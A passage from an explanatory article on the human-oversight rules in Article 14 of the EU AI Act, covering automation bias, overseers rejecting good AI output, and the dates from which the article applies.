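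The article doesn't name the opposite tendency, to reject good output. It requires that overseers can properly understand a system's capacities and limitations, which should help against mistaken distrust. But it has no specific provision for overseers who know that the system works well and reject its output anyway. Such overrides can also harm the rights that the law is meant to protect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred.

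Even for over-reliance, awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. If an insurer gives its supervisors 30 seconds per file, they will probably rely too much on the agent, however well they understand the danger.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under amendments signed in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If such a system is high-risk and intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays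 the same.
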